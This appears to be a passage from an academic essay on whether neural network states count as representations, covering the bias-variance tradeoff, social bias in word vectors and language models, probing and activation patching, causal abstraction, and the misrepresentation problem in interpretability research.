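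Real agents are unlikely to meet the theorem's condition on every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Even so, a simplified version of their method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But 20 states are very few, so we can't infer from this experiment how well the method would work in anything like a real city or a conversation.

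The conclusion is stronger than the older theorem of Conant and Ashby, which Bielecka and Miłkowski used to argue that successful systems need models. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby showed only that, under certain strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model" by that standard.

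But much of the new theorem's strength also comes from its assumptions. The goals in the proof, like the robot's door goals, concern how often particular transitions happen, so an agent that can achieve goals about every transition would almost have to know how often each one happens. An agent whose goals never depend on the colour of the carpet doesn't need to model it. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as nearly all real agents do. An agent that has to cope with changes in its environment, as well as in its goals, needs to know more, including which of two things that occur together causes the other. The transition probabilities usually aren't enough to determine that.

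The theorem is also about what an outsider can recover from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or for anything else. The delivery robot that relies on a table of movements is an example. Anyone who watched its trips could work out the positions of all four rooms, because the table contains that information, but no part of the robot represents the rooms as lying in a line and uses that fact to calculate a trip. A table soon becomes impossibly large as goals get longer and more varied, so a capable agent of limited size probably has to store the information more economically. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and to test it researchers have to look at the agent's activations as well as its behaviour.

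## Must an accurate representation be unbiased?

Evolution and training leave a system with tendencies that its current input does not justify, such as a preference for one way of grouping salt levels over another. When a system has to judge the world from a few noisy signals, the right bias often makes it more accurate than having none, and a learner without any inductive bias could not generalise at all. This contradicts the mirror view, which holds that such tendencies can only get in the way. Social bias is a harder case, because an association can match the statistics of a population and still misrepresent a person.

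### Trading bias for noise

Statisticians usually measure the error of an estimate by its mean squared error, the average of (g − t)², where g is the guess and t the true value. If E(g) is the average guess, we can split each individual error into two parts:

g − t = [g − E(g)] + [E(g) − t]

The first part is how far this guess lies from the average guess, and the second is the bias. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the guesses lie above their own average as much as below it. What remains is

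mean squared error = variance + bias²

By this measure, the thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high has an error of 4, all from bias. The one that is 3 degrees off in a random direction has an error of 9, all from variance, so the biased thermometer is more accurate.

Adding bias can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose a sensor measures a quantity whose true value is 1, with noise of variance 1. The raw reading is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 1. If we halve every reading, the average falls to 0.5, so the squared bias is 0.25, but the variance also falls to 0.25. The mean squared error is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

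| What the consumer uses | True value | Error of raw readings | Error of halved readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One reading | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average of 100 readings | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Halving helps with a single reading only if the true value lies between about −1.7 and 1.7, so it requires a rough idea of the answer beforehand. Unbiasedness matters to a consumer that averages many readings, because averaging cancels out noise but not bias. In the last row, the halved readings end up 25 times worse. A consumer that knew about the halving could double the result and lose nothing, like the controller that subtracts 2 degrees.

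With three or more quantities, one can do better than the raw readings without any prior idea of the answers. As Efron (2013), in *Empirical Bayes and the James—Stein Estimator*, recounts, Charles Stein astonished statisticians in 1955 by proving that their standard method, in use for over a century, could be beaten in this way. In 1961, Willard James and Stein published a rule that does it. Take N independent readings with normally distributed noise of variance 1, let S be the sum of their squares, and multiply every reading by

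1 − (N − 2)/S

If S is small, the readings are probably mostly noise, and the rule pulls them strongly towards zero. If S is large, it hardly changes them. The rule has a lower expected total squared error than the raw readings whenever N is at least three, whatever the true values are. With ten quantities whose true values are all zero, it reduces the expected error from 10 to 2. If the true values were all 10, the reduction would be only about 0.06.

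Efron and Morris tried rules of this kind on baseball players' batting averages, on rates of a disease and on a problem in statistical testing. In each case, the rules had less than half the mean squared error of the ordinary averages.

However, the guarantee covers only the total error. Suppose nine of the ten quantities are zero and the tenth is 4. The expected total error then falls from 10 to about 7.2. The expected error for each of the nine drops from 1 to about 0.5, but the error for the tenth rises from 1 to about 2.9, because the rule treats part of what is unusual about it as noise. A team manager who wants good estimates for the whole squad should be happy with that, but the one exceptional player, whose salary depends on the estimate, has reason to complain. Adding up the errors also assumes that a unit of error matters equally for every quantity, which is doubtful if one is a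 batting average and another is a dose of medicine.

Engineers make the same tradeoff when they train neural networks. A common technique, weight decay, adds a term to the loss that penalizes large weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. The network then fits its training examples a little less closely but often predicts new ones better.

### Why examples never settle the rule

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without an inductive bias can only repeat the examples it has seen. Suppose a learner has to work out at which of the frog's four salt levels, 00, 01, 10 and 11, eggs hatch. Eggs either hatch or don't at each level, so there are 16 possible rules. After the learner finds that eggs fail at 00 and hatch at 01 and 10, two rules still fit, one on which eggs hatch at 11 and one on which they don't.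 Adding more salt levels to the example would not help, because for any level the learner hasn't tried, exactly half of the rules that fit the data predict hatching.

A learner that prefers a single threshold will conclude that the eggs hatch at 11, while one that expects a middle range will conclude that they don't. The second learner is right because this frog's eggs need moderately salty water, although the first learner's rule is arguably simpler.

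The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, generalise the point. They show that every learner is equally accurate on cases it hasn't seen when accuracy is averaged over all possible rules with equal weight. Some inductive biases can still be better than others in our world, because nearly all possible rules are random, and no one has reason to think that salt, gravity and grammar follow rules of that kind. The theorems imply that a learner can do better than chance only because its bias fits the world it is in, but they don't show how well any actual bias fits.

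In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues that this fit is part of why states in a vision network represent anything. His example is a grey photograph of his cat in a hat, with about 1.5 million pixels that can each be one of 256 shades. A learner that memorised the right label for each image would need 256 images to cover every possibility for one pixel and over 65,000 for two, and it could never come close to covering every possible photograph of that size. Yet networks with tens of millions of weights recognise cats in pictures they were not trained on.

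They can do so, in Poldrack's account, because of how engineers wired them. In a convolutional network, each unit in an early layer takes a weighted average over a small patch of the image, with the same weights for every patch. This wiring builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that a shape is the same thing wherever it appears. Later layers combine the results over larger areas, which suits a world where objects are made of parts. The physical world mostly works this way, so the network can ignore the vast majority of possible images, which look like static.

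Poldrack thinks the states in a vision network meet Ramsey's job description challenge because they respond reliably to the visual world, match its structure, and help to produce the right behaviour. If that is correct, removing the network's inductive bias would leave a list of memorised pictures rather than a purer representation.

The argument supports the need for some bias more firmly than the need for this particular one. Vision transformers, a later type of network, have far fewer built-in assumptions about nearby pixels, yet they match convolutional networks when trained on enough images. Poldrack allows for this, since he thinks the necessary structure can come from experience as well as from the architecture. His claim also has a gap between its two halves. The assumption that shapes don't depend on position is part of the network's wiring, not a state that could be true or false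 of a particular cat. The bias therefore seems more like a cause of the match between the network's states and the world than a part of what those states represent.

A built-in assumption can also be wrong for the task. A pawn one square from the far side of a chessboard is worth far more than a pawn on its starting square, so a network that discarded position would misjudge it. An image network can also label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. Poldrack counts this as a genuine misrepresentation because the training objective determines the correct label. Evidently, the similarities the network represents between images only partly match those in the world.

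### The bias paradox

Philosophers encountered the same problem in people. In the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that male dominance had distorted research in history, economics and biology. Many of them also argued that nobody can be impartial, because everyone knows the world from a particular position. In 1993, the philosopher Louise Antony pointed out that these claims are in tension, because if everyone is biased, it is unclear what is wrong with male bias in particular. She called this the bias paradox. *The bias paradox* (2004) argues that the problem arises for anyone who gives up on absolute impartiality, not only for feminists.

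Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, defends bias on much the same grounds as Mitchell. The human visual system, for instance, can work out a three-dimensional scene from a flat image only by making assumptions about what scenes are like. Antony argues against an ideal she calls Dragnet objectivity, after a television detective who wanted witnesses to give him only the facts. She thinks that someone who lived up to it would know less as a result.

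Antony's solution in 1993 was to judge biases by whether they lead to true beliefs, as Scheman (2013) summarises it in *Reply to Louise Antony*. In her later lecture, Antony adds that the same bias can be good in one environment and bad in another. People readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction do. Treating every tick as a possible carrier is sensible, but when people apply the same habit to a religious group after a few of its members commit a violent crime, they form false beliefs about everyone else in it.

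Scheman replies that we want our ways of forming beliefs to give others good reason to trust the results, as well as to reach the truth. When the boy who cried wolf finally sees a real wolf, he is right, but the townspeople would not be justified in believing him. Scheman thinks many people are in a similar position towards scientific institutions with a record of mistreating them. She also argues that interests and power influence what researchers count as evidence, and even which objects they consider worth studying, so politics already affects the methods meant to test for truth.

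The story of the wolf doesn't undermine Antony's test as a test of accuracy. The boy's last warning was accurate even if the townspeople had no reason to trust it, and a state inside a network can likewise be right when no outsider has grounds for relying on it. Scheman's point about methods is more serious. A frog that separates good pools from bad ones will pass every test about eggs, and nobody will notice what it misses unless they think to ask about fresh water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* calls this kind of bias limiting rather than erroneous, and reports the view that inquiry needs several rival biases so that no single set of limits dominates.

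A further objection is that we can only find out which biases lead to truth by investigating, and we need biases to investigate. Clough (2004), in *Having It All*, thinks this problem is unsolvable if we picture values as filters between a person and the evidence, since nobody could step outside their own filter to check it. She recommends treating values as beliefs about the world, which evidence can support or undermine. A network's inductive bias can be checked in this way. Engineers can change the architecture, retrain the network and see whether its predictions improve.

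Passing the check would not make a bias morally acceptable. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, reports the philosopher Miriam Solomon's warning that such tests measure only whether a bias is fruitful for inquiry. Bad values sometimes lead to good science, and good values sometimes lead to bad science. *Underdetermination, holism, and feminist philosophy of science* (Nelson, 2022) similarly describes how feminist philosophers use the gap between evidence and theory to explain both how sexist assumptions entered good science and how feminist assumptions could improve it.

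### What is a word vector accurate about?

The best-known measurement of social bias in learned representations is by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*. They studied an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, or vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In a modern language model, the activations for a word change with the sentence around it.

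For each of 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues measured how much closer its vector was to female words, such as "she" and "woman", than to male ones. The results had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics. Nobody had given the program employment figures, so it had learned a real fact about society from patterns of words.

The same vectors also placed flowers closer than insects to pleasant words, and names common among white Americans closer than names common among Black Americans. The result for names reflects attitudes in the text, not how pleasant the two groups of people are. The program used the same arithmetic for names as for occupations, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes the prejudice about names from the facts about the workforce.

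A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so the 0.90 is evidence of structural correspondence but not of calibration. The correlation could be just as high if the vectors exaggerated every difference, making nursing look almost entirely female and engineering almost entirely male.

The accuracy of the "nurse" vector depends on whether it represents how writers use the word, who works as a nurse, or some particular nurse. It can be accurate about one of these and inaccurate about another. *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) reports a similar mismatch. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women appeared younger than men across occupations. Nine language models had the same association,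 which is accurate about what is on the internet but not about the workforce. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made the women younger and less experienced.

An association that is right about the workforce can still mislead about an individual. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Caliskan and colleagues noted that Google Translate at the time translated the Turkish for "o is a nurse" as "she is a nurse", and the Turkish for "o is a doctor" as "he is a doctor". If nine in ten nurses are women, an internal state that gives a 90% probability that a nurse is a woman is well calibrated, but the translation "she is a nurse" specifies a gender that the Turkish sentence leaves open.

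How much the association should count depends on what else the system knows. If the nurse is called Thomas, and that name is, say, 200 times more common among men than among women, the odds that the nurse is a woman fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 200, or about 4%. A model that still wrote "she" would be misapplying an accurate statistic. When there is no other evidence, relying on the group average resembles the James–Stein rule. It reduces the total error over all nurses, but the remaining errors fall on men. That is acceptable for a hospital ordering uniforms, but not for an employer who has promised to judge each applicant on merit, because the employer has to consider the error for each person rather than the total.

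Antony describes another way a true generalisation can mislead. Someone asks why elite universities have so few women scientists and is told that most women value family over career. Antony thinks the generalisation is probably true, but only because unjust arrangements force women, and not men, to choose between the two. Offered as an explanation, it falsely implies that the preference is part of women's nature. A model could store the correct frequency and still create this false impression whenever another part of the model used the frequency to answer a question about causes.

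### What removing an association costs

Deleting the association seems the obvious remedy. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed doing this to the vectors trained on news articles by finding the direction that separates "she" from "he" and subtracting each word's component along it. If that direction is (1, 0), "nurse" moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). They exempted words like "grandmother", where gender is part of the meaning.

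In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the association survives this treatment. "Nurse" no longer points towards "she", but it stays close to "receptionist" and other words that pointed towards "she" before treatment. When they sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations into two clusters by their treated vectors, the clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before treatment.

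A more thorough deletion would remove more of the prejudice and more of the information. A model that did not represent the link between nursing and women would be worse at predicting text and answering questions about the labour market. In medicine, losing such information could be dangerous, because the normal range for some blood tests differs between men and women.

Training a model to give fairer answers has a different weakness, because it can leave biased associations in place. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Bai and colleagues tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudiced statements. They asked the models, for example, to pair a list of words with either a man's or a woman's name. Stereotypes appeared across race, gender, religion and health, and a model's pairings helped predict its choices when it had to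 decide between two people. A forced choice between two names probably exaggerates the effect, because it records a very slight leaning the same way as a strong one. But the results show that a model's stated views are poor evidence about its associations.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, intervened on internal states instead. They had several language models screen résumés, with realistic details about the company included. Interview recommendation rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black over white and female over male applicants. This is the reverse of what older stereotypes would predict, so we can't assume that a model's decisions simply copy the associations in its training text. Instructions not to discriminate didn't prevent the differences, and the models' written reasoning didn't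 reveal them. In the models whose activations they could edit, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender and neutralised them while the model read the résumés. The difference usually fell below 1%, and the models kept most of their general ability.

This edit does not change the model's weights, so the same model could screen an application with the gender direction neutralised and interpret a blood test with it intact. If the problem is how one consumer uses a representation, it makes sense to correct that use and keep the representation available for others, much as one might fix the delivery robot's visitor screen without changing its map.

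### When the data change

Bias helps most when evidence is scarce or noisy and the bias shifts estimates towards where the truth usually is. Its effect must also shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose a system starts by assuming that some quantity is near zero, and multiplies the average of n readings by n/(n + 1). With one reading this is the halving rule, but with 99 readings it multiplies the average by 0.99, which barely changes it.

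Suppose conditions change and the true value becomes 10. After one reading, the system's expected error is about 25, compared with 1 for the raw reading. After 99 readings, its error is only 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the raw average. A system that halves its estimate however many readings it has would still have an error of 25. So when conditions change, the harm from a bias depends a great deal on whether the bias shrinks as readings accumulate.

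A trained language model is usually somewhere in between. Its weights stay fixed after training, so a bias stored in them can't fade by itself, but the model may have learned to rely more on details in its input, such as the name Thomas. Associations that were accurate when the training text was written can also go out of date. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) computed separate word vectors for each decade of the twentieth century and found that the gender associations of occupations changed with who did those jobs, so vectors from the 1950s would have been a poor guide to the workforce of the 1990s.

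Biased decisions can also keep an association accurate that would otherwise have gone out of date. If employers use a model that favors women for nursing jobs, more nurses will be women, and the next model will learn the association from data that the first model helped to produce. The model's internal representation would then predict who becomes a nurse partly because it influences who is hired. It would describe the workforce accurately, but that would not be evidence that men are less suited to nursing.

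Ordinary testing can miss such biases. Engineers usually test a trained network on data they held back from training, and a bias that helps on the training data will help on the held-back data too. For example, a network that recognises eagles by the blurred backgrounds in wildlife photographs does well on more wildlife photographs. To find out whether it has learned anything about eagles, engineers have to test it on an eagle against a sharp background, or a blurred background with no eagle.

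## What must a test show before an internal state counts as a reliable representation?

If a network still outputs "eagle" for a photograph of an eagle against a sharp background, it has probably learned something about eagles. But the output doesn't show which internal state represents them, or whether any state does. To find out, researchers have to decide what a state must do to count as a representation, then test the states themselves.

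Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property (Misrepresentation). Harding takes these criteria from views that many philosophers of cognitive science share and treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

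In a made-up example, the language model BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation can be true only if some state in BERT represents words' parts of speech, affects the judgment, and can represent them incorrectly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the criteria and give an experiment for each. A researcher tests for information by training a probe, and for use by removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. To test for misrepresentation, they copy the information from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it, and check whether the model makes the predicted mistake. For example, they might copy BERT's state for "verb"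 into a run on a sentence where "waltzes" is a noun and check whether BERT rejects the sentence.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Suppose half the words in a test set are nouns and half are verbs, and a probe labels 90% of them correctly, mislabeling nouns as often as verbs. Someone who hasn't seen the activations needs 1 bit of information per word to tell which it is. The probe's answers supply about 0.53 bits per word, so the activations must contain at least that much. They may also contain more that a better probe might find.

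Accuracy can also overstate what a probe has found. If 90% of the words were nouns, a probe that always answered "noun" would be right 90% of the time and supply no information. A large probe may also memorize individual words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, memorization could explain most of its success, but if it scores only 55% on the random ones, memorization explains much less. Other researchers measure how complicated a probe has to be to reach a given accuracy.

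A layer gets all its information about a sentence from the sentence itself, so the input contains at least as much information as the layer. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out the grammar from the raw sentence without the network's help. Researchers can guard against this by training the same simple probe on the raw input, much as Li and colleagues require for a learned world model, and on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does just as well there, its success is little evidence of what the network learned.

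Even a probe that passes all these checks may have found information that the network doesn't use. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a likely case. Its networks had a locatable internal representation of each simple concept, but they failed a test that tried to delete that representation to see whether decisions about combinations of concepts depended on it. Those decisions seem to have relied on a different part of the internal state, although the deletion may not have worked.

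### Removing information

To test whether a network uses a property that one of its layers encodes, a researcher can find the directions that encode the property and set the activations to zero along only those directions. If performance falls, the network may have been using the information. But any damage can make a network worse, so the researcher needs a comparison. *H-Probes* (2026) compares removing the directions that encode a hierarchy with removing equally many random directions, and with removing the directions along which the activations vary most. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) switches off a set of features linked to grammatical violations, then an equally large random set, and measures the effect on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately.

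Removing information from a network's internal state can produce a state that no real input would. If the network then fails, the cause might be the unusual state rather than the missing information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore requires changes in behaviour that fit the hypothesis about what the state represents and that departure from the training conditions alone could not explain. If behaviour does not change, the result is also ambiguous, since the network may have a second route to the same answer.

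### Swapping a state between two inputs

An interchange intervention, sometimes called activation patching, avoids some of these problems because it replaces one internal state with another that the network itself produced. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss it using a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches.

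One hypothesis is that a network solves this in steps. It works out S, whether the shapes match, and F, whether the faces match, and answers "yes" if S and F are equal. To test whether a certain internal state represents S, a researcher would do the following:

1. Choose a base input in which both pairs match. The network answers "yes".
2. Choose a source input in which neither pair matches. The network again answers "yes".
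3. Run the source input and record the state that supposedly represents S.
4. Run the base input again, replace the same state with the recorded one, and let the later layers finish the computation.
5. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. The shapes now count as different, because S comes from the source, and the faces still match, so the answer should be "no".
6. Compare the network's answer with the prediction.

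A "no" here would be good evidence, because the network doesn't answer "no" to either input alone. The researcher then repeats the test with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network gives the predicted answer. This score is called interchange intervention accuracy.

The test is harder when a network mixes S and F. For example, S and F might each be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, with neuron P holding S + F and neuron Q holding S − F. The later layers answer "yes" if Q is zero. This network never makes a mistake, but neither neuron represents S by itself. S and F have four possible combinations, which gives 16 ways to pair a base with a source.

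| What the researcher copies from the source | Answers that fit the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Neuron P | 8 of 16 |
| Neuron Q | 8 of 16 |
| Both neurons | 8 of 16 |
| The combination (P + Q)/2, which equals S | 16 of 16 |

To make the last kind of swap, the researcher converts the two activations into S and F, replaces S, and converts the result back. In the example above, the base gives P = 2 and Q = 0, which convert to S = 1 and F = 1. Replacing S with the source's 0 and converting back gives P = 1 and Q = −1. Since Q is no longer zero, the network outputs "no", as predicted.

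Trained networks often mix variables together in this way. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which Geiger and other researchers trained a network on this task but could not match any sets of its neurons to S and F. After they rotated the space of activations, a simple way of combining neurons, the step-by-step algorithm fitted.

Causal abstraction generalises the test from one state to a whole algorithm. It requires a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a rule ω that pairs each intervention i on the network with an intervention on the algorithm, so that

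τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that instead. Li and colleagues' equation for a world model also compares two routes, but it only has to hold when nobody intervenes, whereas this one must also hold after interventions.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

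The swaps in the two-neuron network worked only with a map from P and Q to S and F, but that map was very simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. We would therefore learn nothing about how the network works from a perfect match.

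The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer has some state that would lead to each possible output. Roughly, an unlimited map can use these properties to identify the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose new activations that make the later layers produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. The delivery robot had the same problem when its steering system contained a table of every trip, because every trip succeeded even when the robot's own map was blank.

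Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, including for networks that couldn't do the task. In one of their test sentences, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the language model has to supply "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm picks the answer by checking the order of the names. Two of the models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, yet the algorithm could still be aligned with them. Before training, when the weights were still random, the match was perfect for models of every size.

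Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which matching a circuit to a step-by-step algorithm looks like cheating. One part of the circuit checks whether the shapes match, and another calculates the final answer from all four pictures at once. No part checks whether the faces match, but they match exactly when the two parts give the same result. One can therefore define "the faces match" as agreement between the two parts, and the circuit then counts as carrying out the algorithm. But intervening on "the shapes match" in this circuit requires replacing the rule the other part uses to calculate the answer, not just changing a value.

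The test is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the maps, but restricting them means assuming something about how networks encode information, which is part of what they wanted to discover.

The usual solution is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is partly justified because each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous activations, so later layers can easily use any information a linear map can extract. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps also rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But some networks encode information nonlinearly. In small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences, a vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its size encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task,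 so even they may contribute part of the solution.

Another reply is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing than for finding the map, the map mostly failed. Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their answer. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, but deny that every such match explains what the network does. If a child solves the task by comparing S and F, we can expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces. A map that holds only for the original pictures gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which states found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

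Testing for generalisation doesn't completely solve the problem. Some of Sutter and colleagues' elaborate maps worked on inputs they hadn't seen, as long as these were of the same kind. So researchers have to decide how different the new inputs should be, and that depends on what they want to predict.

A third proposal is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues needed an elaborate map to get a near-perfect match with their largest language model before training, but simpler maps sufficed as training went on. This suggests a useful control: checking for the same algorithm in an untrained copy of the network, using the same kind of map. If the match is just as good, training can't explain it. Researchers still haven't agreed on how much accuracy to trade for simplicity, and those who study probes have argued about the same tradeoff for years without settling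 it.

Interchange interventions can still be useful despite these problems. The map from P and Q to S only adds two numbers and halves the result, so it is too simple to contain a hidden solution to the task. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and think different divisions can suit different purposes. That seems reasonable, but a method that lets every algorithm fit every network allows far more than a choice among useful descriptions.

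### What evidence generalises?

A successful swap on one set of sentences supports a claim about those sentences. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than that. They sort claims by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs:

- **Association:** certain activations tend to occur when a model refuses a harmful request.
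- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence on one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, a paper might describe a probe's success by saying that the model "encodes" something. They allow that such wording may just be a habit of the field, so the figure measures loose language more than false findings.

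Even with the right kind of evidence, a researcher must ask which other hypotheses would fit the same results. If every favourable review in a test set is of a comedy, no experiment on those reviews can distinguish a state for "favourable" from a state for "comedy". The researcher also needs favourable reviews of tragedies and hostile reviews of comedies. Likewise, if changing a state changes the model's behaviour, the state is one way to control that behaviour, but other states may control it just as well. The researcher must test for and rule out those alternatives before calling the state *the* mechanism.

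Some researchers think this asks too much, and that success on well-chosen practical tasks is enough to show that a method is useful. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is a good guide to other tasks only if the test rules out explanations for that success that would fail elsewhere. But the practical view seems right for a method that nobody will use beyond the tested conditions.

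Counterfactual claims may be easier to test in a network than in most sciences. A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one internal state changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is still hard to decide which other states to hold fixed during the rerun, and whether the result applies to other prompts.

### The horse and the cow at night

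The misrepresentation criterion is harder to meet than it looks, because networks clearly make mistakes but it is hard to say when an internal state is wrong. Suppose a state in an image network becomes active for horses, and one night it also becomes active for a cow in a dark field. The state might mean "horse", in which case it misrepresents the cow, or it might mean "horse or cow at night", in which case it is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the second meaning joins two conditions with "or".

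The problem arose for theories that explain representation through information. Fred Dretske, the best-known defender of such a theory, held roughly that a state represents what it reliably indicates, as smoke indicates fire. But *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, in Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that there is a horse only if there is a horse. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) likewise distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. The liquid in the faulty thermometer, for example, carries correct information about the room although the printed scale is wrong.

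To test an indicator account in a network, one would record the state over many kinds of image and look for the description that best predicts when it is active. Suppose a test set has 200 horses, 20 cows at night and 780 other images, and the state is active for all the horses and 15 of the cows. "Horse" fits 985 of the 1,000 images. "Horse or cow at night" fits 995, all but the five cows that didn't activate the state. "Horse, or cow at night that looks enough like a horse" could fit all 1,000. So choosing the description with the best correlation favours descriptions under which the state makes no errors.

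In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen argue that much interpretability research uses tests that don't allow for misrepresentation. For example, researchers often look for a state that is active when, and only when, horses are present. If the network is sometimes wrong about horses, the state that represents them will fail this test. It may seem to represent several unrelated things when it actually represents horses and is sometimes mistaken.

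### What was the state selected for?

Millikan answers that a state's function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops is failing at it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating horses even when it responds to a cow. Theories that explain content through such functions are called teleosemantic. The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines this idea with the earlier one. On his view, an internal state must have some relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and processes like natural selection and learning explain why systems that exploit such relations arise.

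Wentworth and Petersen apply the idea to networks by replacing evolution with training. To know what an internal state represents, researchers would have to study what training optimised it to do, as well as what it does now. They could save copies of the network during training and check which examples strengthened the connections that activate the state. They could also retrain the network without horses, or without cows at night, and see whether a similar state still develops. If it develops without the cows but not without the horses, that would be some evidence that its function concerns horses.

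One reader of the dialogue objects that if the training examples included no cows at night, nothing selected against responding to them, so the history fits both "horse" and "horse or cow at night." The reader suggests looking instead at future selection, so that a state malfunctions if later experience would correct it. But a network's weights usually stay fixed after training. Whether the horse state was wrong tonight would then depend on whether a company decides to retrain the network next year, and that decision seems to have little to do with whether the state misrepresented the cow.

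Another objection is that training may not give individual states such specific functions. Training selects for the performance of the whole network, and a network could recognise animals perfectly even if each state responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, submarines and the legs of tarantulas, provided that later layers combined the states well. This objection is hard to answer in general, but an interchange intervention can test whether later layers use a given state as evidence of a horse in particular.

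Training rewards language models for predicting text, and some of that text is false. If a state for "the Earth is flat" helps a model continue an essay by someone who believes it, the state does what training selected it to do. Petersen says the model may not be misrepresenting anything by its own standards. The state might still be wrong about the planet, but its training history gives no clear reason to think it is about the planet rather than the essay.

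### Does the state lead to bad predictions?

Another comment on the dialogue gives a rival answer, which interprets the state by what it leads an observer to expect, regardless of its history. If the horse state leads the observer to expect that a torch will reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer instead thought brown fur and black and white patches were equally likely, the state probably meant "horse or cow at night" all along. Wentworth says that a similar comment is closer to his own view than the selection-based account.

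Harding explains incorrect representation in much the same way. A state is incorrect if it leads the later part of the system to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. This usually, but not always, makes the system worse at its task.

The test is fairly direct if a network's output is a picture of the world. For example, a network might be trained to turn dark photographs into daylight ones by comparing its output with real daylight photographs of the same scenes. A researcher could activate the horse state and see what appears in the output. The table shows what each account implies if the horse state becomes active for a cow at night.

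| Training and behaviour | Indicator account | Selected function | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training included cows at night and penalised drawing them as horses, but the network draws a horse | No error | Error | Error |
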